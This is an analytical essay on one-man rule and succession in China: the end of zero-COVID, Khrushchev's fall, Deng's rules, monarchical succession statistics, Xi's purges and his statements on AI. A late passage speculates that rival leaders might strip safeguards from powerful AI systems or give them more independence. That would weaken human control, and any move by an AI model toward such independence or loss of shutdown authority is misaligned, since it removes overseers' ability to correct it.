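From January 2020 the Chinese government tried to stop every outbreak of COVID-19 with mass testing, contact tracing, quarantine and local lockdowns. For two years this worked well. *Inferring China's excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* estimates from internet searches for mourning and funeral terms that China had about 1.48 million fewer deaths than normal between January 2020 and November 2022. The United States lost more than a million people to the disease over the same period. Xi and the party press presented the contrast as proof that China's political system was superior, which made the policy harder to give up.

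The Omicron variant, which reached China at the start of 2022, spread too easily for these methods to contain. Shanghai's 25 million people spent about two months in lockdown that spring, and some ran short of food. On 5 May the Politburo Standing Committee told officials to fight any words or deeds that cast doubt on the zero-COVID policy. China's economy grew by 3 percent that year, against a target of about 5.5.

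That same month Cai and colleagues published a model that forecast 1.55 million deaths within six months if Omicron spread freely, along with advice on opening up safely in stages. *Excess mortality in Mainland China* (Fung, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reviews it alongside later estimates. In October Xi defended zero-COVID at the party congress. In late November a fire in an apartment block in Urumqi killed ten people, and many Chinese blamed lockdown barriers for trapping the victims. Protests followed in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities, and some people in Shanghai called on Xi to step down. On 7 December the government abandoned zero-COVID.

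The protests may not have been the main cause of the end of zero-Covid. Local governments were running out of money for testing, and the leadership had already begun to loosen quarantine rules on 11 November. Omicron was spreading in so many places that containment might have failed whatever Xi decided.

About nine in ten people caught the virus in the wave that followed. The authorities reported about 81,000 hospital deaths by the end of January 2023. Four national studies in Fung and colleagues' review estimated between 0.71 and 1.87 million excess deaths. The review rates all four at high risk of bias, because the researchers had no access to death records and relied on internet searches, obituaries or a household survey. But the records of one Shanghai district show 20,990 deaths in eleven weeks, 2.7 times the expected number. The highest national estimate, from *Excess All-Cause Mortality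 in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy*, falls within the 1.3 to 2.1 million deaths that the forecasting firm Airfinity had projected for an abrupt exit.

Whether zero-COVID saved lives overall depends on how many people died in the exit wave. Subtracting the study of internet searches' estimate of about 713,000 deaths from the number of lives saved earlier leaves a net gain of 767,000 lives. If the exit killed 1.87 million people, the result is a net loss of about 390,000. Both calculations compare China with a world that had no pandemic. If the government had let the virus spread in 2020, before anyone had a vaccine, the toll would probably have been much higher than either estimate. So the early policy was defensible, and the serious error was to keep it through 2022 without preparing to end it.

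The government had the means to prepare. In late November 2022, only about 40 percent of people over 80 had received a booster dose, according to official figures. That left about 21 million of the roughly 36 million people in that age group without one, and China had given about that many doses in a day at the peak of its 2021 campaign. Frail people at home take longer to reach, but the government had seven months to reach them after Cai and colleagues published their forecast. Regulators also never approved foreign mRNA vaccines for Chinese citizens, although the Chinese vaccines worked less well against Omicron. The exit then came in winter, when hospitals are busiest.

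Concentrated authority helps to explain why China's exit from zero-Covid was fast and unprepared. A government that has to win over a legislature or coalition partners usually argues about a reversal for months, which gives hospitals and families time to get ready. Xi's government had nobody to win over, so the public learnt of the change when it happened. The officials best placed to prepare had the most reason not to, because their careers depended on keeping cases at zero, and stockpiling medicine for a mass outbreak would have meant planning for the failure of a policy that the Standing Committee had forbidden anyone to doubt.

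New Zealand's government, which had also tried to eliminate the virus, announced in October 2021 that it would stop trying. It eased restrictions as vaccination approached 90 percent of those eligible and reopened the border in stages during 2022. But New Zealand had an easier task than China, with five million people and more effective vaccines. Many old people in Hong Kong were also unvaccinated when Omicron struck in early 2022, so one man's authority can't fully explain China's low coverage.

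### Colleagues who overrule or remove the leader

If colleagues overrule a leader but leave him in office, he may later overrule them. Zhou Enlai and Chen Yun cut back Mao's investment plans in 1956, and Mao reversed their policy at the Nanning conference in January 1958. The Soviet leadership removed Khrushchev from office in 1964.

By 1964 the members of the Presidium, as the Soviet Politburo was then called, knew that Khrushchev could override their votes. He had made Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, a Hero of the Soviet Union after the Presidium voted against it, according to the CIA's *The Soviet Political Scene* (1964), a memorandum written two months after his fall. In November 1962 he split the party into industrial and agricultural branches despite considerable opposition at the top. Harvests from his best-known farm scheme, which ploughed up dry "virgin lands" in Kazakhstan,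 kept falling after 1958, and in 1962 the region delivered only half its quota, *Time* reported. In 1963 the Soviet Union made the largest foreign grain purchases in its history. Boris Ponomarev, a senior party official, told Austrian communists that the fault lay with Khrushchev's erratic policies and his disregard for scientific advice that contradicted his views.

Fear for their own positions probably moved Khrushchev's colleagues as much as policy did. He had called a Central Committee meeting for November 1964, and they expected another farm reorganisation and perhaps changes in senior posts. The CIA's analysts guessed that his colleagues saw removing him as "a now-or-never proposition", but admitted that the motives were still far from clear. The historian Joseph Torigian likewise says in The Diplomat's *Elite Power Struggles After Stalin and Mao* (2022) that the plotters felt they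 had to act before Khrushchev purged them. On 14 October the Central Committee voted him out.

Khrushchev had survived an earlier attempt to remove him in June 1957. Most of the Presidium turned against him, but he managed to summon the full Central Committee, where the army and the security organs supported him, as the Cold War International History Project recounts. In 1964 the head of the KGB, Vladimir Semichastny, sided with the plotters. He kept their secret and replaced the agents in Khrushchev's offices before the Central Committee met. The committee had the formal right to choose the leader in both years, but its members could use it against Khrushchev only once his security service had abandoned him.

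The successors moved quickly, and the Central Committee reunited the party on 16 November. Nikolai Podgorny, who had been the most wholehearted supporter of the split in 1962, gave the main speech for ending it (Chotiner, *Dismantling an Innovation*, 1985). The new leaders also eased limits on private plots and paid farms more for their produce (Gerner and Hedlund, *Stagnation*). Poland's leader, Władysław Gomułka, had argued with Khrushchev in private, mainly over Germany, but considered it unthinkable to criticise Soviet policy openly (Polish United Workers' Party, *Stenographic Protocol of the II Plenary Session of the Central Committee*, 1964). After Khrushchev's removal, he told his colleagues that he had never understood why the party should split or why farmers should plant maize and peas regardless of conditions (Polish United Workers' Party, *Excerpt, Note from the Session of the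 Political Bureau and the Secretariat*, 1964).

But Khrushchev did not make farm policy alone. Zelenin, in *N.S. Khrushchev's Agrarian Policy and Agriculture in the USSR*, notes that the Central Committee held at least fourteen sessions on agriculture under him. By blaming him, the other members could avoid explaining their own votes.

Khrushchev's removal also created a danger, because he had held final authority over Soviet forces and his successors had not settled who would inherit it. When the American ambassador asked Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko who now manned the Soviet end of the emergency hot line between Moscow and Washington, Gromyko could not tell him. The CIA's analysts thought that a collective leadership could handle many problems, though inefficiently, but was totally unsuited to some, including this one.

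### Waiting for a death

After Lushan, no group in the Chinese leadership could remove Mao as the Presidium removed Khrushchev. Deng (1980) told colleagues in *Remarks on Successive Drafts of the "Resolution on Certain Questions"* that Mao's leadership had been generally correct before 1957 but that he made more and more mistakes afterwards. Mao stayed in power for nineteen years after 1957.

The delay in correcting a leader's errors is clearest in Chinese farming. Anhui province tried household farming in 1961, but Mao stopped it a year later. Peasants there returned to it in 1978, two years after he died, and the party permitted it in poor regions in 1980 and soon afterwards in most of the country.

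A ruler's death removes the main obstacle to change, but someone still has to make it. Lysenko kept his influence after Stalin died because Khrushchev supported him. Mao's first successor, Hua Guofeng, at first endorsed a pledge to uphold all of Mao's policy decisions. Deng, whom Mao had purged twice, had less reason to defend those decisions.

### The rules that Deng introduced

In August 1980, *On the Reform of the System of Party and State Leadership* (Deng, 1980) proposed rules to prevent another Mao. Deng attributed the party's past errors partly to particular leaders but more to its organisational systems, arguing that sound systems could restrain bad people and unsound ones could push good people in the wrong direction. He traced the decline of normal debate to the 1958 criticism of those who had opposed "rash advance" and the 1959 campaign against "right deviation". He wanted leaders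 to give up some of their many posts and take decisions collectively, and said that "No leading cadre should hold any office indefinitely."

China's 1982 state constitution limited presidents to two consecutive five-year terms. That year's party charter required a congress every five years and a Central Committee meeting every year. Unwritten customs supplemented these rules. Politburo members retired at 70 after 1997, and at 68 from 2002. Hu Jintao and then Xi rose as designated successors, and the party did not bring corruption charges against past or present members of the Standing Committee or the Central Military Commission.

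*Burying Deng* (Czin, 2025) points out that the least important of these rules were the most explicit. The term limit covered only the presidency, the weakest of the top leader's three posts. No written rule has ever limited how long one person can lead the party or chair the Central Military Commission. The National People's Congress abolished the presidential limit in March 2018, by 2,958 votes to 2, which added little to Xi's formal power. Czin thinks Xi had the limit removed mainly to show that he could. Xi had already allowed corruption cases against retired members of both bodies, and in 2022 he kept the general Zhang Youxia past retirement age while easing out Li Keqiang, the premier, who was young enough to stay.

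Deng had weakened his own rules well before that. Torigian, in *China's leadership power increasingly concentrated*, argues that Deng used the 1980 speech largely to attack Hua Guofeng, whom he was then pushing aside, and that Hua was the more collegial of the two. Hu Yaobang, Hua's successor as party leader, proposed that leaders have equal votes and take turns chairing meetings, but Deng refused. He removed Hu in 1987 by a process that broke the party's rules. He resisted formalising the rules because doing so reminded him of the separation of powers, and he insisted that any leadership needed a "core".

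Deng Xiaoping often avoided holding meetings so that Chen Yun would have no chance to argue with him. Chen could not stop the expansion of the special economic zones, where foreign firms could invest, or the freeing of prices in 1988, or the revival of reform in 1992. With a veto, he might have prevented the price reform, which set off panic buying and which the leadership soon suspended, but he might also have blocked the other two, which contributed a great deal to China's later growth.

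### What makes such rules binding

Fewsmith (2021), in *Balances, Norms and Institutions*, defines institutionalisation at the top of a party as widely accepted, hard-to-change rules for how leaders rise and hand over power. China's rules lacked "third-party enforcement", someone other than the leader who can hold him to them. Without it, leaders ignore rules that become inconvenient. Jiang Zemin, who led the party from 1989 to 2002, used the retirement age to get rid of rivals. The rule also constrained him a little, because the limit of 68 later forced out his closest ally, Zeng Qinghong, but it worked only while other leaders were willing and able to enforce it.

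Politicians as well as courts can enforce a limit on a leader's time in office. Mexico's presidents under the Institutional Revolutionary Party left after six years partly because every ambitious politician in the party stood to gain from the next vacancy. In the United States, George Washington's custom of serving no more than two terms lasted until Franklin Roosevelt won a third in 1940. Since 1951 a constitutional amendment has limited presidents to two terms, and courts and state election officials can enforce it. In China, officials who might have objected to Xi Jinping increasingly owed their posts to him. He also broke unwritten customs one at a time, so there was no single moment when everyone could agree that he had gone too far.

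Some specialists think that collective leadership had discredited itself by 2012. Czin describes how rivals on the Standing Committee stalled many of the reforms Hu Jintao and his premier, Wen Jiabao, attempted, and how the unwritten protection for top leaders let corruption spread for decades. Fair Observer's *Is Xi Jinping the World's Number One Autocrat?* (2025) adds that the army had become almost independent of civilian control. If so, many insiders may have wanted a stronger leader, which would help explain why nobody defended the rules. *Chinese Politics Since Hu Jintao* (2023) doubts that Xi's strongman rule rested on consensus, because policies in his early years so often contradicted each other. It attributes his rise to a contest between conservatives and reformers that began in the 1980s, which it follows from 2002 to 2017. Under either explanation, the rules depended on a balance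 between rivals and failed when one side became much stronger.

### Constrained governments also persist in error

Governments with many veto players also make mistakes that last for years. In November 1967 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, warned President Lyndon Johnson that continuing the present course in Vietnam would be dangerous and costly. The last American combat troops left in March 1973, after two presidential elections and years of hostile press coverage.

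The one-child policy is an even more awkward case, because the consensus-minded leaderships of Jiang and Hu kept it after its original reason had largely gone. By the early 1990s Chinese women were having fewer than two children on average, but the policy did not end until 2015, three years after Xi took power. As the committee model implies, requiring many people's consent to change a policy also makes a bad policy harder to end.

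These delays are as long as many under personal rule, so the cases do not show that one-man governments are generally slower to correct themselves. How quickly evidence of the error appears seems to matter at least as much as the type of government. A failed crop or a collapsing currency is hard to deny for long, while people can argue about population forecasts and distant wars for years. The Turkish comparison, though it covers only one country, is the best sign that concentrated power itself lengthens the delay, because the leader and his belief stayed the same while his control over the central bank grew.

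Comparing how long famous mistakes lasted also understates what veto players do, because it leaves out the mistakes they prevented. If a cabinet rejects a fertiliser ban, or an independent central bank refuses to try a currency experiment, there is no mistake to time. Sah and Stiglitz's model suggests that a second judge does most good before a bad project starts.

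## How uncertain succession affects long-running technology policy

Chip factories, weapons projects and research programmes often outlast the leader who starts them, so their future depends partly on who comes next and whether that person keeps the earlier leader's promises. Officials can plan for this if the country has a succession rule, an accepted procedure for deciding who takes power when a leader dies or leaves. Personalist rulers have good reason to avoid such a rule and rarely leave one.

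### The heir problem

In 1952 the political scientist John Herz described what he called the crown-prince problem. A named heir gains if the ruler leaves power early, because the heir will rule for longer and the ruler can no longer choose someone else. The heir also has the means to remove the ruler, since officials who expect to work for him one day start doing him favours. Naming no heir is dangerous too, because as the ruler ages, his supporters can't count on anybody to reward their loyalty after he dies, and some of them may seize power before a rival does.

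Naming one heir also disappoints the other contenders. Sharman (2023), in *Coup Risk and Designated Successors in Autocracies*, gives the example of Robert Mugabe, who made it clear that his wife would succeed him as president of Zimbabwe. This left the rival candidate no route to the presidency except a coup, and Mugabe lost power in 2017.

An heir is more dangerous if the ruler has a habit of discarding heirs. Suppose that in any year the ruler has a small chance m of dying and a small chance d of dismissing his heir. The chance that the heir ever inherits is then about

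m / (m + d)

If m is 3 percent and d is 2 percent, the heir has a 60 percent chance of inheriting and will probably wait. If d rises to 10 percent, his chance falls to 23 percent and a plot looks more attractive, although failed plotters usually face much worse than losing their jobs. The ruler can work this out too, so each heir he discards gives him more reason to fear the next one.

### What succession rules do for a regime

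Medieval and early modern Europe has the longest record of different succession rules. The economist Gordon Tullock argued that inheritance by the eldest son solves both halves of the heir problem, because everyone knows who comes next and the son is young enough to wait for the throne. In *Delivering Stability* (2014), Kokkonen and Sundell tested this on 961 monarchs who ruled 42 states between 1000 and 1800. They counted a monarch as deposed if domestic enemies murdered him, forced him to abdicate or killed him in a civil war.

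| | Eldest son inherits | Elite elects the monarch | Next brother inherits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of monarchs | 451 | 386 | 124 |
| Share deposed | 16% | 49% | 57% |
| Average years on the throne | 21.6 | 12.4 | 9.1 |
| Average age gap between monarch and successor, in years | 22.3 | 15.3 | 9.6 |

Kings may have been safer for other reasons in the places and centuries where sons inherited, so Kokkonen and Sundell also estimated the yearly risk of deposition with a Cox model, the method Way and Weeks used for nuclear programmes. The risk was 75 percent lower under inheritance by the eldest son than under election, and 63 percent lower after controlling for parliaments, religion, foreign threats and the age of the state. Twelve states changed their succession rule during the period. When Kokkonen and Sundell compared each state only with itself at other times, the risk was still 66 percent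 lower under inheritance by the eldest son.

Inheritance by a brother was the most dangerous arrangement. In the comparison within states, it carried about 2.6 times as much risk as election, which usually left no clear heir. Kokkonen and Sundell conclude that a ruler is better off without an heir than with one of about his own age. Some of their evidence is partly circular. Monarchs succeeded by brothers were four times as likely to have lost the throne by force as those succeeded by sons, but a brother who overthrows a king often becomes the next king. The comparison between rules does not have this problem.

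A follow-up study used monarchs' natural deaths to separate the effect of succession from other factors (abstract quoted in Opalo 2020, *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe*). It covered 28 states over 800 years and found that successions substantially raised the risk of civil war. The risk fell sharply where inheritance replaced election.

Settling the succession by birth means giving up any attempt to choose a good ruler. Rousseau remarked that people had preferred to risk having children, monsters or imbeciles as rulers rather than argue over the choice of good kings. Kokkonen and Sundell find some evidence of this drawback. In the eleventh and twelfth centuries, foreign enemies removed more monarchs from states where the eldest son inherited, perhaps because the system produced poor war leaders, and the rule became an advantage only after two or three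 centuries. In a country with dangerous technology, even a peaceful succession can pass control to somebody with terrible judgement, and only other people with a veto can protect against that ruler's mistakes.

Modern dictatorships seldom use hereditary succession, but some set succession rules in their constitutions. *Countering Coups* (Frantz and Stein 2017) finds that dictators with succession rules face fewer coup attempts, because ambitious insiders gain more by waiting than by plotting. *Winning the Game of Thrones* (Meng 2021) finds that African autocracies whose constitutions name the vice president as successor are more likely to have peaceful transitions. A vice president has money and staff to deter challengers, and Meng argues that designating a successor who lacks a power base does little good.

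Sharman trained a machine-learning model on 2,400 country-years from 103 countries to estimate the risk of a coup in each, and found that autocracies at high risk were less likely to have a vice president. If secure rulers are the ones who appoint deputies, their security could explain both the deputies and the absence of coups. Frantz and Stein had tried to rule this out with instrumental variables, a technique that uses only those differences in succession rules that have no connection to coups except through the rules themselves. The technique depends on good instruments, which are hard to find for political institutions. Succession rules and stability clearly go together in modern dictatorships, but it's less certain that the rules cause the stability.

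A ruler's death doesn't usually bring down the regime, even without a succession rule. Sharman cites an estimate by Kendall-Taylor and Frantz that about a quarter of autocracies collapse after the autocrat dies. Other kinds of exit are more dangerous, and only 43 percent of regimes were still intact a year after a leader lost power through a coup, civil war, foreign intervention or similar means. Parties also help regimes survive. In *Hereditary Succession in Modern Autocracies*, Brownlee (2007) studied 258 non-monarch autocrats since the Second World War and found that rulers who had risen through a party were mostly succeeded by someone from the same party. Xi rose through the Communist Party, which would very probably survive his death, so the uncertainty is mainly about who would run it and which policies the new leader would keep.

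Under China's constitution, the vice president takes over if the presidency falls vacant. Han Zheng became vice president in 2023, just after retiring from the Politburo Standing Committee, which makes him a good example of a designated successor without a power base. No equivalent rule names a successor as general secretary or chairman of the Central Military Commission, the two posts that hold real power, so the Central Committee would have to choose.

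### Mao's heirs

Mao named three heirs, and none of them kept power for long. In September 1961 he told Field Marshal Montgomery that Liu Shaoqi would succeed him. Liu was already head of state, and he gained standing by helping the country recover from the famine, which made him a stronger successor but also a greater threat to Mao. At a plenum in August 1966, early in the Cultural Revolution, Mao had him demoted from second to eighth in the party ranking. The party expelled him two years later.

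Mao then turned to Lin Biao, who had replaced Peng Dehuai as defence minister and had persistently flattered Mao. The party charter of April 1969 formally named Lin as Mao's successor. That October, amid fears of a Soviet attack, Lin's staff issued an order in his name that put the armed forces on alert, by some accounts including China's few nuclear missile units. Mao seems to have learnt of it afterwards, though historians disagree about this and about how much it alarmed him. Within a year he was moving against Lin's allies. In September 1971 Lin died in a plane crash in Mongolia while fleeing China with his wife and son. The party said that he had plotted to kill Mao. Many historians think the son did the plotting and doubt how much his father knew. Either way, being named successor in the charter had not made Lin feel safe enough to wait for Mao, who was 77, to die.

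For a while Mao seemed to favour Wang Hongwen, a former textile worker from Shanghai who became the party's third-ranking leader in 1973, while in his thirties. Wang was young enough to wait for power, as Tullock's theory recommends, but he had few supporters among the generals and older officials. In 1976 Mao settled on Hua Guofeng, the minister of public security, and is said to have written him a note that read, "With you in charge, I am at ease." Hua was a compromise between factions and had not been at the top long enough for others to fear him.

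Mao died on 9 September 1976. On 6 October Hua, with the support of the senior marshal Ye Jianying and the head of the leadership's bodyguard, Wang Dongxing, arrested Mao's widow Jiang Qing, Wang Hongwen and two of their allies, the group later known as the Gang of Four. Hua then held the top posts in the party, the government and the military commission, which even Mao had never done, but this did not give him lasting authority. Deng returned to office in 1977 and gathered support from officials who had suffered in the Cultural Revolution. Hua gave up the premiership in 1980 and the party chairmanship in 1981.

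Mao's death led to a reversal of his policies that no colleague had managed while he was alive, and during those five years it went far beyond farming. In December 1977 about 5.7 million people sat the first national university entrance examination in more than a decade. In March 1978 Deng told a national science conference that scientists were part of the working class, an important change for people the party had treated as class enemies. The party cleared Liu's name in 1980, and in 1981 it passed a resolution that blamed Mao for the Cultural Revolution.

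However, the correction depended on who won. If the Gang of Four had arrested Hua, they would presumably have kept most of Mao's later policies, and their leaders were younger than Deng. The new leaders also made a large mistake. Hua's ten-year plan, announced early in 1978, called for 120 big projects and 60 million tons of steel by 1985, and ministries rushed to sign contracts for foreign factories that the country could not afford. The leadership cut the plan back in 1979 at the urging of Chen Yun, who had tried to stop Mao's investment rush of 1956. Hua took most of the blame, although Deng had been at least as keen on foreign technology. The change of leader in 1976 made errors easier to correct, mostly because no one person was yet strong enough to silence critics.

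### China before the 2027 congress

Xi is 73 and has no visible successor. The plenum of 26–29 October 2026 set the next party congress for the second half of 2027. It will probably meet in the autumn, when Xi will be 74. In Infobae's *Xi prepara su cuarto mandato sin delfín* (2026), the sinologist Xulio Ríos names Ding Xuexiang, a 64-year-old vice premier and Standing Committee member, as someone to watch, but sees no conclusive sign that Xi is grooming him.

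Xi has meanwhile removed many of the officials who might have succeeded him. The Central Military Commission is down to Xi and one general. Another 35 full members of the Central Committee have come under investigation or lost their seats in the legislature, according to the *South China Morning Post*. The disciplinary agencies punished 680,000 people between January and September, including 105 at or above provincial or ministerial rank.

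Xinhua's *Shanghai Party chief Chen Jining under investigation* (2026) announced on 24 November that Chen was being investigated for suspected severe violations of discipline and law, but gave no details. Chen, an environmental engineer with a doctorate from Imperial College London, was president of Tsinghua University, environment minister and mayor of Beijing before becoming party secretary of Shanghai in 2022. Xi and his premier, Li Qiang, both held the Shanghai post earlier in their careers. According to ABC News' *China investigates Politburo member and Shanghai party chief Chen Jining* (2026), Chen is the fourth Politburo member to fall in the current term, after the generals He Weidong and Zhang Youxia and the former provincial leader Ma Xingrui. The four make up a sixth of the 24 members the Politburo had in 2022.

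Nobody outside the leadership knows why. Bishop (2026), in *Another Politburo member goes down*, acknowledges this and notes that rumour had pointed to a different Politburo member, Yuan Jiajun of Chongqing. Yang (2026), in *Xi Jinping’s Succession Conundrum*, thinks Chen's suitability as a successor was his greatest liability. The Yale political scientist Daniel Mattingly had called him a potential successor on a podcast in October 2025, and officials may have begun to cultivate him. Yang is a long-standing opponent of the party and offers no direct evidence, but the argument closely matches the crown-prince problem.

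The Carnegie Endowment's *The Politics of Discipline Will Define China’s 2027 “Campaign” Season* (2026) offers a different explanation: Xi has made discipline a permanent part of how the party governs itself and uses it to vet the next generation of officials, so a senior official can be removed without being anyone's rival. The four cases fit this explanation slightly better, since two of the men were soldiers in their sixties or seventies and nobody regarded Ma as a likely heir. Both explanations could also be true. Whatever the reason, Tan (2026) points out in *The political puzzle of Shanghai party chief Chen Jining’s rise and fall* that Chen's career had seemed to show what sort of leadership Xi wanted but no longer does.

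Most observers expect Xi to take a fourth term as general secretary. Tatlow and Feng (2026), in *China's purgemeister Xi Jinping strikes again*, predict that he will unless his health fails. That term would keep him in office until 2032, when he will be 79. The article also reports that a Chinese businessman in Tokyo wrote an open letter urging him to step aside, but a letter from abroad is weak evidence of opinion in the party.

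Newtalk's *習近平21大繼續連任 學者：目前未見接班人跡象* (2026) reports on a September conference talk by the Taiwanese political scientist Wu Yu-shan. Wu is certain that Xi will stay for a fourth term if nothing changes before the congress. If Xi's health or a challenge inside the party forced him out, he might keep some influence, as Jiang Zemin did by holding on to the military commission until 2004, but with no plan in place the handover would be disorderly. If Xi stays while his colleagues retire at the usual age, Ding would be the only other member left on the Standing Committee. Wu expects that Xi would then look less and less legitimate beside younger colleagues, and would resort to more purges at home and more aggression abroad.

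In Wu's remaining scenario, Xi lets the other senior leaders stay past retirement age too, as Leonid Brezhnev did in the Soviet Union. Wu considers this the most stable outcome and hopes for it, despite Brezhnev's usual association with decline. Officials who all benefit from staying have no reason to plot, and a secure leader has less need to prove himself over Taiwan. The Soviet record is less reassuring. Brezhnev's government invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968 and Afghanistan in 1979, when he was already very ill, and the stability ended with the deaths of three leaders within 28 months. Soviet technology policy also became more rigid. The government chose in the late 1960s to copy IBM's computers and was still doing so in the 1980s, as its machines fell further behind. Xi's purges also fit this scenario badly, since Brezhnev protected his colleagues' jobs, whereas Xi removed another member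 of the Politburo two months after Wu spoke.

Xi might also choose an heir late. Hu Jintao spent ten years on the Standing Committee before he took over, and Xi spent five, so somebody promoted in 2027 could succeed him in 2032. He may prefer to wait because naming an heir would give power to a subordinate whose decisions he could not entirely control or predict, according to Asia Society researchers quoted by Infobae. The monarchs' experience suggests that he should look for someone young. Ding is nine years younger than Xi, about the same as the gap between medieval kings and their successors when brothers inherited. An official born in 1975 would be 22 years younger, the average gap when sons inherited. The Carnegie Endowment reports that 40 percent of the officials recently promoted to full membership of the Central Committee were born in the 1970s. They have little experience at the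 top, so an heir from this group would probably need more than one term to prepare.

The risk of waiting is that Xi may die or fall ill first. If the chance of that is 3 percent a year, only a rough guess for a man of his age with excellent medical care, it is about 14 percent over the five years between the 2027 congress and the next one.

### What this could mean for AI

Nobody seems to have studied how an uncertain succession affects AI policy. Some of the likely effects have precedents in earlier technologies, and the rest are conjecture.

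Projects can collapse when their patron loses power. The Soviet rocket designer Vladimir Chelomei rose quickly after he hired Khrushchev's son Sergei in 1958. When Khrushchev lost power in 1964, investigators examined Chelomei's bureau, and it soon lost a long-range missile and a planned space plane. But it kept the rocket later called Proton, which flew for decades, and a smaller missile that Soviet forces later deployed in large numbers. Projects had a better chance of surviving if the armed forces or industry also supported them.

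If the same pattern holds for AI, a new Chinese leader would probably continue to develop it, since the army, the ministries and the companies all want stronger systems. Commitments to restraint are more fragile because they often have no such supporters. In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was not a treaty, and Biden has since left office. Xi's successor might abandon it, but that is conjecture, and the Chinese army may well have its own reasons to keep people in charge of the weapons. If Xi had committed the country to a reckless AI project, his successor might also stop it, as Mao's successors stopped collective farming, provided that the damage was still reversible.

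Uncertainty about succession may also change policy while the ruler is alive. Kokkonen and Sundell cite the economist Mancur Olson's argument that an autocrat who can't trust his elite has little reason to make long-term investments and does better to buy off his rivals. China's heavy spending on chips under Xi is hard to reconcile with a strong version of this argument. But work on AI safety may suffer more than work on AI capabilities, because its benefits come later and are harder for a ruler to show off. An ageing leader might also rush a project to see it finished. This is a guess, and China offers no clear precedent, since Mao was 61 and settled in power when his bomb programme began.

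Rivals have competed for control of a dangerous technology before. When Stalin died in March 1953, Lavrenty Beria ran both the security police and the Soviet nuclear programme. His colleagues arrested him in June, and in July the premier, Georgy Malenkov, accused him before the Central Committee of ordering a hydrogen bomb test without telling the government. The test went ahead on 12 August under new managers. The struggle did not interrupt the programme, but for some months its head was also a contender for power, and his colleagues apparently did not know everything he was doing with it.

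In a succession struggle, advanced AI might be more useful to a contender than a nuclear weapon, which would be of little help against a rival in the same government. AI that searches phone records, messages and camera footage could reveal who is meeting whom. The 1964 plot against Khrushchev succeeded partly because the head of the KGB kept it secret, and whoever controlled such a system could likewise protect his friends' secrets and expose his enemies. A contender might therefore try to take over the system, or order a company to let him use its data centres. He might also remove safeguards that slowed the system down, or give it more independence because he trusted it more than he trusted his staff. These steps are all conjecture, but the last would be the most serious because it would make loss of control more likely when nobody had clear authority to shut the system down.

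The damage a succession struggle could do depends on how long it lasts. Hua arrested the Gang of Four 27 days after Mao's death, and Beria's colleagues arrested him less than four months after Stalin's. In a struggle that short today, rivals could fight only over AI systems that already existed. The contest between Hua and Deng lasted nearly five years, long enough at the present pace for companies to train many generations of stronger models while the leaders were preoccupied with their rivalry.

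There is current evidence from China of officials avoiding decisions. Brookings' *Why is Xi Jinping purging leaders of his own party?* (2026) describes fear among officials at every level of the party. Infobae reports that Xi complained, in a speech published in October, that some officials ignore or misapply his directives while proclaiming their loyalty. Fear is only one possible cause, because officials may also disagree with an order or lack the money to carry it out. But when nobody knows who will be in charge in a few years, a decision that pleases the present leader may count against an official under the next one, so the safest course is to refer decisions upwards.

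The effect on AI would depend on what happens when officials do nothing. Since August 2023, companies in China have had to pass a security assessment and register with regulators before they offer many generative AI services to the public, so a nervous regulator could delay a release by not signing. But the rules exempt research and development that companies do not offer to the public. Training would continue unless somebody ordered it to stop, and an official who gave that order would risk being blamed for slowing a national priority. If a company reported alarming behaviour in an unreleased model, the decision might pass from the city regulator to the ministry and then to Xi's office while the model kept running. This scenario is a guess, but officials delayed in much the same way before China left zero-COVID, even though the evidence was visible in hospitals.

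## Xi Jinping's stated views on AI and who can change them

If officials pass hard decisions about AI up to Xi's office, much depends on what he thinks of the technology. Very few people can know that, but his public statements on AI go back at least to 2018, and party leaders repeat set phrases so faithfully that a new one is usually deliberate.

### What Xi has said since 2018

On 31 October 2018 Xi presided over the Politburo's first study session on AI. At these sessions a specialist usually lectures, the members discuss the subject, and Xi closes with a speech that the state news agency, Xinhua, summarises for the public. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) quotes him urging scientists to explore the field's "uncharted zones" and calling AI a strategic lever in global technological competition. The leadership also wanted AI to be "safe, reliable,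 and controllable".

The second session, on 25 April 2025, came three months after the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1, a model close to the best American ones of the time. According to Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025), Xi told the Politburo to mobilise resources nationwide, rely on China's own technology and "prioritize application-oriented development". He also spoke of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Webster and Loke's *Forum* collects specialists' reactions for Stanford University's DigiChina project. Two contributors, Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, which works on AI safety in China, noted that the leadership had never before called AI risks unprecedented. Xinhua had also given safety a whole paragraph, when such reports normally contain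 only a sentence or two on it.

In July 2025 Xi complained to a conference on urban policy that officials looking for projects always chose AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles. *People's Daily* reported that he asked whether every province had to develop its industry in those directions. He was worried about waste, as local governments had been building data centres faster than they could find customers. He said nothing about AI being dangerous.

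Xi gave his fullest statement on AI on 17 July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The conference began in 2018, but he had not attended in person before, according to *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era* (Ma, 2026). In the official translation, *Full text* (Xi, 2026), he asked "How to get along with thinking machines?" and called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to ensure that "AI is always under human control". He also encouraged open source, without mentioning that open release conflicts with control, and objected to countries that stretch the idea of national security too far, presumably a reference to American export controls.

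Xi and Donald Trump then met in Washington in September 2026 and agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence. The term "super intelligence" does not appear in Xinhua's reports of Xi's earlier speeches. When the two met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi urged their countries to cooperate on safety, while Trump rejected global rules for AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

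### What the speeches reveal about his beliefs

Officials draft Xi's speeches, and Xinhua publishes the parts the party wants people to read. Almost any head of government would say at an international conference that AI should stay under human control, and would probably give much the same speech however worried they were about it. Such a speech is therefore weak evidence of how worried Xi is. A leader can also keep his real view private, as Stalin did for months with Lysenko.

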